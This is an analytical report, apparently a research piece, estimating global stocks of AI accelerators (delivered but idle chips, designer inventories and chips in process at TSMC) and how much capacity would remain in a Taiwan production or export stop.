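Lack of power has held up other chips. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted by the investor Tunguz in *What if we run out of capacity*. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power ready for servers. The chips in Epoch AI's January count would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and data centres need roughly twice as much power as the chips in them. But Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting,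 and Microsoft owned about 3.5 million H100e, so "a bunch" could mean a few days' purchases or several months'.

Cloud companies' accounts don't show how many delivered chips are not yet running either. They may report assets not yet in use as "construction in progress", but this category can combine servers with unfinished buildings and electrical equipment, so a large increase may mean only that a company is putting up more buildings.

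Satellite images offer a more independent check because they show when a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment are ready. Epoch AI combined such images with company statements and estimated that about 1 million of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were running at two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, at the end of 2025. So at least 70% of the chips were running, and probably more, since some of the other 400,000 were presumably in use elsewhere. This check is rough because the estimates for individual sites could be wrong by half, and Amazon may have meant that its chips were already in operation when it said they had "landed".

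The same method can't yet give a world total because Epoch AI's satellite-based survey covers only a minority of the world's AI chips and concentrates on the largest sites. The survey is also better at showing that a building isn't ready than at showing whether its chips have been delivered.

Sales figures make a huge, long-lasting stockpile of idle chips unlikely. Companies may buy chips before they can install them, to be sure of having them later, but they would eventually run short of money or reasons to continue. Epoch AI argues that if sales keep growing healthily, the industry probably has not had severe installation problems recently.

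Applying one average delay to every chip also tends to overstate the number not yet running. Suppose the stock of delivered chips triples each year, a third of chips start work at once and the rest wait a year. If every chip instead waited the average of eight months, 48% of the stock would be running. The actual share is 56%, because recent deliveries make up most of the stock and a third of them are already in use.

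### Whether the 2026 shortage has reduced the wait

Several changes suggest that chips now sit idle after delivery for less time than they did in 2025. The GB200's overheating problems are over, and CoreWeave had already shortened its installation times. CNAS judged that chips replaced electricity as the tightest limit on growth in 2026, which also implies that fewer chips are waiting for power. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of using a GPU had risen by about 30% during the year, so owners have more to gain from getting chips running quickly.

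The change may be modest, however. In February 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, still listed power and land alongside the supply chain among the company's constraints. A shortage also gives buyers a reason to take every chip they are offered, even when the building that will house them isn't ready. And server makers still need time to assemble the racks.

A delay of six weeks to three months seems a reasonable estimate for late 2026, and six months now looks too long for the industry as a whole. With 50 million H100e delivered and growth of about 2.5 times a year, a six-week delay would leave about 5 million waiting, and a three-month delay about 10 million. The shortage has probably shortened the wait without reducing the number of waiting chips, because deliveries have grown so much. Even if the typical delay has halved since 2025, more computing capacity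 is in transit or awaiting installation than a year ago.

Some of these chips would not be safe in an export stop. Epoch AI counts a chip when Nvidia delivers it to a server maker, so the total includes chips inside Taiwanese server factories, and no public source shows how many. The chips would therefore cover an export stop for somewhat less time than the delay suggests. Builders could keep working on data centres for the chips already in the buyer's country, and they might catch up while no new chips arrived.

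### How much capacity would remain without replacements

Epoch AI's totals include every chip sold since 2022, including any that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely. A simple way to estimate retirements from this range is to assume that no chip leaves service in its first three years, and that the chips bought in any one year then leave at a steady rate until none remain after six. A sixth of them would be gone at three and a half years, and half at four and a half.

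The table applies this to the estimated 50 million H100e delivered by early December 2026, as if designers had sold all of each year's chips in the middle of that year. The table includes chips still waiting to be installed.

| Year of sale | Delivered, million H100e | In service or waiting now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
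| 2025 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Total | 50.5 | 50.1 | 48.7 | 44.2 |

Without any replacements, 97% of today's capacity would remain after 12 months and 88% after 24, an average loss of about 0.5% a month. Losses would be small at first because rapid growth has kept the stock young, with the average H100e only about a year old. They would speed up as the large purchases of 2025 and 2026 started to reach three years old in 2028 and 2029.

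The result depends heavily on the low end of the lifespan range. If every chip stopped working at exactly three years, 89% of capacity would remain after 12 months but only 61% after 24. This assumption is very pessimistic. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space, and in a cutoff they would have no newer ones to buy. Scarcity was already keeping the H100 in demand in 2026, three years after most buyers first got it. However, a lack of spare parts for servers could shorten chips' useful lives.

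The waiting chips would make up for most or all of the losses from retirement. If 5 to 10 million of the 50 million H100e are not yet running, today's services and training use 40 to 45 million. After two years of retirements, about 44 million would be left, so once owners had installed all of them, running capacity would be close to today's or slightly above it.

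## What company accounts show about stored chips and parts

Chip designers also hold finished but unsold accelerators, and parts for many more. Epoch AI's totals of delivered chips exclude this stock, so it would add to the supply from chips already installed or waiting to be installed. Most of the evidence comes from listed companies' quarterly accounts. Nvidia's matter most because its chips provide about 65% of the world's AI computing capacity. In July 2026 Nvidia's inventory was worth about four months of sales, measured at cost, but less than one month's worth was ready to sell.

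### What each category contains

Accountants sort inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods, according to how far each part has progressed.

Raw materials are parts that Nvidia has received but not yet put into production. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up about half the value of the raw materials meant for AI chips, with a range of 30 to 70%. The rest includes power components and substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the server. Raw materials don't include dies, so a company could own billions of dollars of them and still be unable to build an accelerator.

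After TSMC hands over the dies, testing and cutting take one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more weeks. Work in process therefore ranges from bare dies worth a few hundred dollars to accelerators that need only one more test before sale. It would also include any die bank.

Finished goods are the most useful stock in a cutoff because they need no further parts or packaging. But not all of Nvidia's finished goods are AI chips, because the company also sells gaming cards, network switches and ordinary processors.

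### Nvidia's inventory in 2026

In January 2026 Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. The total rose to about $25.8 billion in late April. In August, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had risen to $31.6 billion in late July. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of the July total, compared with 42% a year earlier. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) gives a total of $39.7 billion for late October, without a breakdown, and links the increase to the launch of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

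Stock recorded at cost has to be compared with the cost of sales. Nvidia's cost of sales in its July quarter was $24.1 billion over 91 days, or about $265 million a day. At that rate, its $31.6 billion of inventory would last 119 days. Finished goods made up $6.9 billion of that inventory, or 22%, and would last only 26 days.

The table repeats the calculation for other quarters. The 2025 inventory totals come from a copy of the finance chief's commentary published by Boardroom Alpha. The October 2025 cost of sales comes from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. The January 2026 cost of sales is an estimate based on Nvidia's full-year totals, and the October 2026 figure is calculated from the $115.8 billion of revenue and 74.8% gross margin that Nvidia reported.

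| End of quarter | Inventory, $ billion | Quarterly cost of sales, $ billion | Days of inventory | Unfinished, days | Finished, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 106 | 45 | 61 |
| October 2025 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 119 | – | – |
| January 2026 | 21.4 | About 17 | 115 | 67 | 47 |
| April 2026 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 115 | – | – |
| July 2026 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 119 | 93 | 26 |
| October 2026 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 124 | – | – |

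Nvidia's total inventory stayed close to four months of sales throughout, but finished goods became a smaller share of it. Nvidia had two months of finished goods in July 2025 and less than one month a year later. Over that year, their value fell from $8.7 billion to $6.9 billion, while quarterly cost of sales nearly doubled. Strong demand is the likely reason. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply.

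If finished goods were still 22% of inventory in October, Nvidia had $8.7 billion worth, enough for 27 days of its sales. Nvidia accounts for 65% of the world's capacity, so this stock equals about 18 days of shipments for the whole industry, or roughly 2 million H100e. This assumes that AI chips sell about as fast as Nvidia's other products. If Taiwan's exports stopped, only the finished chips already outside Taiwan would be available, and the balance sheet does not show how many there are.

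### How growth and memory prices affect the figures

Dividing inventory by the past quarter's cost of sales overstates how long a growing company's stock would last, because the stock has to supply the next quarter's larger sales. Nvidia's cost of sales rose by 21% between the July and October quarters. At the October quarter's rate, July's total inventory would last 98 days instead of 119, and its finished goods 22 days instead of 26. If cost of sales rises by 21% again, October's total inventory would last 102 days instead of 124.

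Rising memory prices distort the figures in another way, by making stocks look larger than they are. Suppose an accelerator costs $7,000 to make, half of it for HBM, and a designer holds complete sets of parts for 1 million accelerators. The inventory is worth $7 billion. If the designer had bought the HBM at prices 50% higher, the inventory would be worth $8.75 billion but would still be enough for only 1 million accelerators. Dividing $8.75 billion by the old cost of $7,000 would wrongly give 1.25 million.

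Higher prices also make the inventory seem to last longer. The chips a company sells today contain memory it bought months ago, so the cost of sales reflects old prices while newly bought stock reflects current ones. In the example, 60 days of parts would look like 75 until the cost of sales caught up with the higher prices.

This probably explains some of the growth in Nvidia's unfinished inventory, which rose from $12.6 billion in January to about $24.6 billion in July. Hsiao attributes the change in the mix to scarce memory that Nvidia bought well before Rubin's main production. Some of the extra $12 billion was therefore additional stock, but the total does not show how much of the increase came from more memory and how much from higher prices.

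### Converting dollars into chips

Epoch AI converts the value of Nvidia's inventory into a number of chips. Nvidia doesn't publish what share of the inventory is for AI chips, so Epoch AI uses the share of revenue that comes from data-centre GPUs, which it puts at 70 to 80%. It then divides the value of that share by the cost of making each chip, which it estimates from the prices of dies, memory, packaging and smaller components, with an allowance for parts scrapped in failed packaging. It also has to assume a mix of chip models, and for January's work in process it assumed 80% B300s and 20% B200s.

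Estimates of partly made chips need an extra assumption, because some of these chips already contain expensive memory and others are only bare dies. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the chips in work in process have reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82%, based on the time a chip spends at each stage.

This example uses 75% of January's $8.8 billion of work in process, or $6.6 billion, and the same illustrative cost of $7,000 for a complete accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer made with TSMC's 4-nanometre process costs about $18,500. If 40 dies on a wafer pass testing, each costs about $460, so the two dies in a Blackwell GPU cost a little over $900.

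If 70% of the unfinished GPUs have reached packaging and carry the full $7,000 of cost, and the other 30% carry only $900, the average is about $5,200 per GPU. The $6.6 billion then represents about 1.3 million GPUs (3.2 million H100e), including about 900,000 that have reached packaging. Assuming $7,000 for every GPU would give only 940,000. The total runs from 1.1 million to 1.6 million across Epoch AI's range for the packaged share.

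The other 400,000 or so would still need memory. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia's January raw materials included about $1.4 billion of HBM for AI chips. At $3,500 per GPU, that would be enough for roughly all of them, if the memory was of the right type. The two stocks probably no longer matched in July, after Nvidia had bought memory well ahead of production.

Estimating AI chips' share of inventory may be the weakest step. A product's share of revenue is a poor guide to its share of inventory if profit margins differ widely between products. Suppose AI chips bring in 75% of revenue and cost 20% of their selling price, while everything else costs 40%. AI chips would then account for only 60% of the cost of sales, and probably a similar share of inventory. Using 75% would overstate the number of AI chips by a quarter.

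### The H20 chips that Nvidia wrote down

Export controls provide a partial test of Epoch AI's method. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, for sale in China under American export rules. In April 2025 the US government restricted those sales too, and Nvidia wrote down H20 inventory, removing $1.9 billion from its accounts that it no longer expected to recover. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion by its estimate of the cost of making one H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range.

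This supports Epoch AI's estimates of manufacturing cost. It does not test the AI share or the share of unfinished chips in packaging, because the write-down covered a single model and Epoch AI treated all of it as finished chips.

Nvidia's total H20 charge for that quarter was $4.5 billion, more than twice the write-down of stock. The rest presumably came mainly from commitments to buy parts that Nvidia could no longer use.

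A write-down removes value from the accounts, but the chips may still be in a warehouse. Nvidia recorded a $180 million reversal in the July 2025 quarter, which usually means a company has sold some of the written-down stock. But H20 sales were only about $50 million in the October quarter because large Chinese orders never came, according to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. Nvidia reported no H20 reversal in the April 2026 quarter and an insignificant one in the July quarter. Hundreds of thousands of H20s may therefore still exist but add almost nothing to reported inventory.

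A stock of 650,000 H20 chips would provide little extra cover. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the stock amounts to about 0.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), less than a day of the world's shipments in late 2026.

### The H200 chips held for China

A larger stock of unsold chips remained in the accounts at full cost. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably intended to sell in China once the American government approved exports. Epoch AI estimates that each cost $3,480 to make, or about $2.4 billion in total. If AI chips made up 75% of January's finished goods, they came to $6.6 billion, and the H200, an older model, accounted for more than a third of that.

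These chips did not fit Epoch AI's general assumption that Nvidia sells its finished goods within about a quarter, so it subtracted them before converting the remaining finished goods into Blackwell chips. It estimates that Nvidia completed 37% of them before the third quarter of 2025, 45% in that quarter and 18% in the fourth quarter.

Sales figures also suggest that the stock was selling slowly. VectorShift's summary puts revenue from the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200, at about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter. At $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 70,000 chips, so selling 700,000 at the same pace would take more than two years. Sales may have been slow partly because Nvidia was saving the chips for Chinese buyers.

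It is unclear what became of the H200s. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the following quarter, so it did not expect to sell them there soon. It may have sold them elsewhere, since the shortage had raised the rental price of even the older H100. Nvidia's stock of finished goods fell by $1.9 billion between January and July, which is consistent with it having sold most of the H200s, but sales of other products could equally explain the fall.

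If Nvidia still had all 700,000 H200s in July, they accounted for $2.4 billion of its $6.9 billion of finished goods. That would leave about 17 days of stock for everything else, rather than 26. The H200s would still be useful in a cutoff, because buyers would take older chips they might otherwise pass over. They equal 0.7 million H100 equivalents, or about 12 days of world shipments at the late-2025 pace and about five days at the late-2026 pace.

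### Supply commitments

Nvidia's inventory is small next to its supply commitments, which are contracts to buy parts and manufacturing services. Those commitments grew from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $390 billion in October 2026, mainly through long-term contracts for memory. Memory commitments had reached $160 billion when Nvidia reported its July results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

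At the October quarter's cost of sales, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. No supplier holds that much stock. Most of the goods would have to come from future production, some of it in factories not yet built. In November, Nvidia announced an agreement under which the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the added capacity in the third quarter of 2028. The site is in Taoyuan, Taiwan, so a cutoff that stopped accelerator deliveries could also stop these substrates.

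Nvidia's October deals with six other suppliers have a similar timetable. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that the deals cover substrates, packaging, testing and optical components, with the additional supply due from 2027 through 2028. They may give Nvidia more chips later and help it outbid competitors, but they don't add to the number available when a cutoff begins.

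Headline figures sometimes mix commitments with stock. Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's "total supply" in the April quarter at almost $145 billion, including purchase commitments and prepayments. Only about $25.8 billion of that, or 18%, was inventory. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a larger total of $540 billion in October, which also includes commitments to customers.

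Memory suppliers might keep delivering under their contracts after Taiwan was cut off, leaving Nvidia to pay for memory it had few ways to package. The H20 charge reflected the same problem on a small scale, as Nvidia bore the cost of parts it no longer had a use for.

### AMD's inventory

AMD's accounts are harder to interpret because AI accelerators are a smaller part of its business. In March 2026 it had $8.0 billion of inventory, made up of about $0.75 billion of raw materials, $4.7 billion of work in process and $2.5 billion of finished goods. Its Instinct accelerators brought in about 21% of revenue in 2025. Epoch AI assumes they account for a larger share of inventory, about 40%, because AMD said the stock it was building up was mainly advanced data-centre products. Those products also include server processors, so the range is wide, from 15% to 70%.

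The central assumption gives $1.0 billion of finished Instinct accelerators. If each costs about $7,000 to make, that is about 140,000 accelerators, with a full range of roughly 50,000 to 250,000. If each was twice as fast as an H100, even 250,000 would equal only about 500,000 H100e.

AMD's finished goods doubled during 2025, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, while its work in process rose by only 11%. Epoch AI thinks unsold accelerators may have contributed, because demand for the MI325X was weaker than expected and export controls blocked sales of the MI308X, AMD's chip for China. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X stock in the second quarter of 2025, but export licences later allowed it to sell some of the chips, and it reversed $360 million of the write-down in the fourth quarter.

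### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's and Amazon's balance sheets leave out chips that their partners still hold. Once either company installs chips in its own data centres, it counts them as equipment rather than inventory. Amazon reports a large inventory, but most of it is products for its online shop.

The partners' accounts are little help in estimating stocks of Google's and Amazon's chips. Besides Google's TPUs, Broadcom sells network chips and custom accelerators for other customers, and it does not divide its inventory among them. Even estimating its TPU revenue requires several assumptions. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking, based on comments by Broadcom's management, and assumed that TPUs accounted for 85% of the rest, or about $5.5 billion. Amazon's partners, Marvell and Alchip,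 also have other customers.

Epoch AI has no inventory figures to work from, so it estimates production from sales trends. It estimates that about 441,000 TPUs (90% range: 261,000 to 628,000) and about 390,000 Trainium chips (give or take 30%) shipped in the first quarter of 2026. These figures show how many chips a month of stock would contain, but not whether the partners had that much.

Google's and Amazon's chips together provided about 24% of delivered capacity at the end of 2025, so if the partners had a month's supply of finished chips, they would add about a week to the world's cover. The industry probably had about three weeks of finished but undelivered accelerators in late 2026, based on an estimated 18 days from Nvidia, a few days from AMD and up to a week from the partners. The total could be as low as two weeks or as high as five. It excludes the 5 to 10 million H100e that designers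 had delivered but buyers had not yet put to work.

### Suppliers and server makers

The inventories in other companies' accounts cannot simply be added to the designers' inventories, because some cover the same chips and others combine AI parts with unrelated products. The table shows where each stock appears and what it might overlap with.

| Stock | Where it appears | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|
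| Wafers in process | TSMC's work in process | TSMC's total also includes phone and computer chips |
| Dies and chips in packaging | The designer's or its partner's work in process | A count of chips at TSMC's packaging plants would include them again |
| HBM | The memory maker's inventory, then the designer's raw materials | The same memory may appear twice if the companies report on different dates |
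| Finished accelerators | The designer's or its partner's finished goods | A server maker may count them after a later sale |
| Accelerators in unfinished servers | The server maker's or the buyer's accounts | Epoch AI's total of delivered chips already includes them |

TSMC's total inventory is a poor guide to how many AI wafers it has in process, and production times are a better one, because AI chips use only about a tenth of its advanced wafers.

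SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also make ordinary memory, so their total inventories do not show how much HBM is unsold. A large unsold stock was unlikely in 2025, because Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used about 90% of the $35 billion of HBM sold that year, with Nvidia alone using 69%. If Nvidia took the same share of the fourth quarter's $11.2 billion market, it was using about $600 million a week. Its estimated January stock of $1.4 billion would then have lasted a little over two weeks. The stock was probably worth more by July, but it would last longer only to the extent that Nvidia had bought more memory and not just paid higher prices.

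Server makers such as Hon Hai and Wistron may hold large numbers of accelerators while they build servers. They record these chips at the price they paid rather than Nvidia's cost. When a cloud company buys the chips and sends them to the server maker for assembly, the chips may not appear in the server maker's inventory. In either case, the estimated delay between delivery and operation already accounts for these chips.

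### What is known about designers' die banks

Nvidia and AMD do not publish a separate figure for dies in storage. Nvidia's work in process in January was worth about 47 days of sales, measured at cost, which is less than the eight weeks that Epoch AI allows for packaging, assembly and final testing. Normal production could therefore explain the whole balance, and there is no sign of a large reserve of nearly finished chips.

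A reserve of bare dies would be much harder to detect because dies are cheap compared with finished accelerators. The two dies in a Blackwell GPU cost a little over $900, so $1 billion would buy enough for about 1.1 million GPUs, or 2.7 million H100e. That is about three weeks of world shipments at the late-2026 pace, but $1 billion was only 4% of Nvidia's unfinished inventory in July. An error of a few percentage points in Epoch AI's assumptions could hide a die bank of that size.

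Designers had some reason to build a die bank in 2025, when packaging and memory limited production more than wafers did. Dies could have accumulated while waiting for packaging. There was less reason in 2026 because TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full, and extra dies for the newest chips would have taken wafers from current production. New models also arrive quickly, so a designer with too many old dies could face losses like Nvidia's on the H20. Huawei built a large die bank because it expected to lose access to TSMC, but Nvidia and AMD have had no comparable warning.

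The safest assumption seems to be that American designers have only the dies they need for normal production, though they may have a reserve of a few weeks. Dies are small and light, so storing a reserve abroad would cost little, but it would help in an export stop only if a packaging plant outside Taiwan could turn the dies into accelerators.

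## Production times, unfinished chips and output outside Taiwan

Most unfinished AI chips are still wafers inside TSMC's factories. TSMC doesn't publish the number, but Little's law gives an estimate from the length of each production stage and the rate of finished output. In early December 2026, probably about 21 million H100e were between the start of fabrication and the final test, compared with about 50 million that designers had delivered since 2022. Nearly all of the unfinished chips would reach buyers over about five months after a production stop, but almost none would after an export stop, because the lines that package them are in Taiwan.

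### How long each stage takes

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the time between a finished wafer and the sale of its accelerator at about 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. The dies then enter CoWoS packaging about 8 weeks before the sale, with a range of 6 to 10. Those last eight weeks cover packaging, final assembly and final tests, which Epoch AI does not time separately.

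Neither interval includes the time TSMC needs to make the wafer. Epoch AI wanted to compare the number of wafers used for AI chips with the number TSMC produces, which it estimates from TSMC's wafer revenue. TSMC records that revenue when it ships a finished wafer, so the 10 weeks also start then. Epoch AI labels this interval "logic die fabrication", but treating it as the time a wafer spends in the factory would leave out more than half of the production time and more than half of the unfinished chips.

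TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of the missing stage, the time it takes to make a wafer. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC put its inventory at 82 days of sales, measured at cost (张, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript). An unfinished wafer carries about half of its eventual cost on average, because TSMC adds cost fairly steadily as the wafer moves through the factory. If unfinished wafers make up half of the inventory, they are worth 41 days of sales, and a wafer takes about twice that to make, or 82 days (12 weeks). If they make up three-quarters, a wafer takes about 123 days (18 weeks).

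This is an average for everything TSMC makes. The most advanced chips have more layers than older ones, so they probably take longer. On the other hand, TSMC's sales were growing by 16% a quarter, which makes its inventory look large relative to the past quarter's costs. The estimates below use 13 weeks.

| Stage | Time used here | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 13 weeks | 12 to 18 weeks |
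| Wafer testing and cutting | 2 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and final test | 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Server assembly and installation | Not included | 6 to 13 weeks |

The first three stages take 23 weeks, or 5.3 months. Server assembly is already included in the wait between delivery and operation, and there seems to be no good separate figure for it.

Epoch AI uses the same eight weeks for the time until an accelerator is finished and the time until it is sold, although finished accelerators usually wait a few weeks before they are sold. Here the eight weeks run only until the accelerator is finished, so the designers' stocks of finished goods must be added.

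### From one wafer to finished accelerators

Nvidia's B300 is a good worked example. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, whose top chips contain two large dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to I-Connect007. The newer Vera Rubin platform brought in only $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the October 2026 quarter, so Blackwell chips were probably still a large part of production.

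Each die measures nearly 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. That is 858 square millimetres. A wafer is 300 millimetres across, but the outer 3 millimetres are unusable, which leaves a circle with a diameter of 294. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies that fit, where d is the usable diameter and S is the area of one die, is

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

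The first term divides the area of the circle by the area of a die and gives 79. The second subtracts the about 22 dies that would run over the edge, leaving 57.

Not all of these dies work. At a yield of 70%, the wafer has 40 good dies, enough for 20 GPUs. Epoch AI's yield range of 50 to 85% would give 28 to 48 good dies.

Packaging uses a second set of 300-millimetre wafers, which carry the wiring between dies and memory. Two B300 dies side by side measure 52 by 33 millimetres. HBM stacks are 11 millimetres square, and a row of four along each long side of the dies brings the package to about 52 by 55 millimetres. Sixteen packages fit on a packaging wafer, in rows of three, five, five and three.

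Some packages also fail. The older version of CoWoS has a yield of 95 to 99%, and Epoch AI assumes a somewhat lower yield for the more complex version that Blackwell needs. At a 94% yield, a packaging wafer produces 15 working B300s. The 20 pairs of dies from the original wafer become about 19 working B300s, or 47 H100e.

### How many chips are in process

If designers delivered 2.5 times as much computing capacity in 2026 as in 2025, they were shipping about 4 million H100e a month by early December, equivalent to 1.6 million B300s. The real mix also includes TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators, but treating everything as B300s allows a comparison with what TSMC can make. At the yields above, 1.6 million B300s a month require about 85,000 logic wafers (the wafers that carry the processor dies) and 107,000 packaging wafers.

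The packaging figure is close to TSMC's capacity. Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000. At the lower estimates, AI accelerators would need nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That would fit with the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where chief executive C. C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. But two months earlier, CNAS had cited an assessment of CoWoS as "tight but easing".

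TSMC's revenue provides a check on the number of logic wafers. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $46.7 billion. Late-2025 figures suggest that about 85% of revenue comes from wafers, with the rest from packaging and other services. The 3-nanometre process accounted for 33% of wafer revenue and the 5-nanometre family, which includes the B300's process, for 28%. That gives $13.1 billion for 3-nanometre wafers and $11.1 billion for the 5-nanometre family.

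At Epoch AI's central prices of $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, TSMC shipped about 1.29 million of these wafers in the quarter, or 430,000 a month. The method worked reasonably well for 2025, when its quarterly totals for 3-nanometre wafers were 4 to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. If TSMC has raised its prices since then, the true number for 2026 is lower.

AI accelerators would therefore use about 20% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, twice their share in 2025. This is roughly as expected, because deliveries of AI computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold while TSMC's output of these wafers grew by about a third. So 4 million H100e a month looks plausible, though it is probably nearer the top than the middle of the range that TSMC's packaging lines could support.

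The table multiplies this rate by the length of each stage. The last column shows the amounts if the chips in process were on course to keep shipments growing 2.5-fold a year. In that case, the early stages hold more chips than the late ones.

| Stage | Weeks | Constant output, million H100e | Growing output, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 13 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
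| Packaging, final assembly and final test | 8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Total | 23 | 21.2 | 26.1 |

The constant-output total equals about 8.5 million B300s. The 12 million H100e in fabrication correspond to roughly 250,000 wafers.

The largest uncertainty is how long chips take to make. The total at constant output falls to 18 million H100e with the shortest plausible times (12 weeks to make the wafer and 8 weeks afterwards) and rises to 29 million with the longest (18 and 14 weeks). Dies may also have been waiting for packaging in the second half of 2026, when packaging capacity was short. Each week of waiting would add almost a million H100e to the middle row.

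Nvidia's accounts can be used to check the later stages. Its work in process in January 2026 converted to about 3.2 million H100e. Nvidia was then shipping roughly 1.2 million H100e a month, or 2.8 million in ten weeks. The two figures share some of Epoch AI's assumptions, so their agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence.

### Deliveries after a production stop

In a production stop, the chips closest to completion come out first, and the wafers that TSMC had only just started come out last.

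| Month after the stop | Where the chips were when it began | Deliveries at constant output, million H100e | Deliveries on a growing trend, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In packaging or final test | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Mostly entering packaging | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | In wafer testing, or nearly finished wafers | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | Wafers about halfway through the factory | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | Wafers in their first weeks | 4.0 | 5.6 |
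| 6 | Wafers started in the last nine days | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | None | 0 | 0 |

Buyers would therefore notice little for five months. Actual deliveries would tail off more gradually than in the table, because some batches move faster than others. Across the full range of production times, the last chips would come out about four and a half to seven and a half months after the stop. Designers could also sell their finished goods, which would add about three weeks.

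The growth in the last column may be too optimistic. Even with 130,000 packaging wafers a month, all used for B300s, TSMC could produce only about 4.9 million H100e. Deliveries of 5.2 or 5.6 million would need either more packaging lines or more computing capacity in each package, some of which Rubin should provide. Without either, the same chips would take slightly longer to arrive.

TSMC would also need a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because about two-thirds of the unfinished capacity has not reached packaging and has no HBM attached. A halt in Taiwan would not directly stop HBM production. But CNAS points out that some parts of memory chips also come from logic wafers, so a memory maker that buys those parts from TSMC could eventually run short.

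Designers could not change which chips the unfinished wafers become. CNAS reports that in March 2026, when sales of the H200 to China stalled, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from that chip to Vera Rubin. It could do this only for wafers that TSMC had not started. If TSMC stopped today, buyers would receive whatever mix of chips the designers had ordered over the previous three months.

Because production takes months, a short stop would affect deliveries only after a delay. If TSMC started no wafers for two months and then resumed at its old rate, deliveries would continue for five months, stop for about two and then resume. Buyers could use the five months' notice to slow their installations or save some chips as spares. The gap in deliveries would be longer if production took longer to restart.

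The last chips would still have to go into servers and data centres. If that took six weeks to three months, the number of running chips would keep rising until about seven or eight months after TSMC started its last wafer.

### What an export stop leaves

If exports from Taiwan stopped, the 21 million H100e in process would be unavailable, except for any outside Taiwan, mainly in Arizona.

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips and can make dies for Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went there in October 2025 to mark the first production Blackwell wafer. The factory has had no obvious trouble with quality. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reported better yields there than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

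Neither Nvidia nor TSMC gives a figure for AI wafers from Arizona, but the factory's size sets a rough limit. The Economist puts Arizona at 3.5% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, which would be about 15,000 of the 430,000 wafers a month above. If all 15,000 were B300 wafers, they would produce about 280,000 GPUs a month, or 0.7 million H100e, which would be 18% of world shipments.

The true share is probably much smaller, because the factory has other customers. AMD (2026) announced in December that it had validated its current EPYC processors there and planned to make the next generation in Arizona too. EPYC processors are server CPUs, general-purpose chips that work alongside accelerators. However, the first factory was still increasing its output in 2026, so its capacity may now be somewhat above 15,000 wafers a month.

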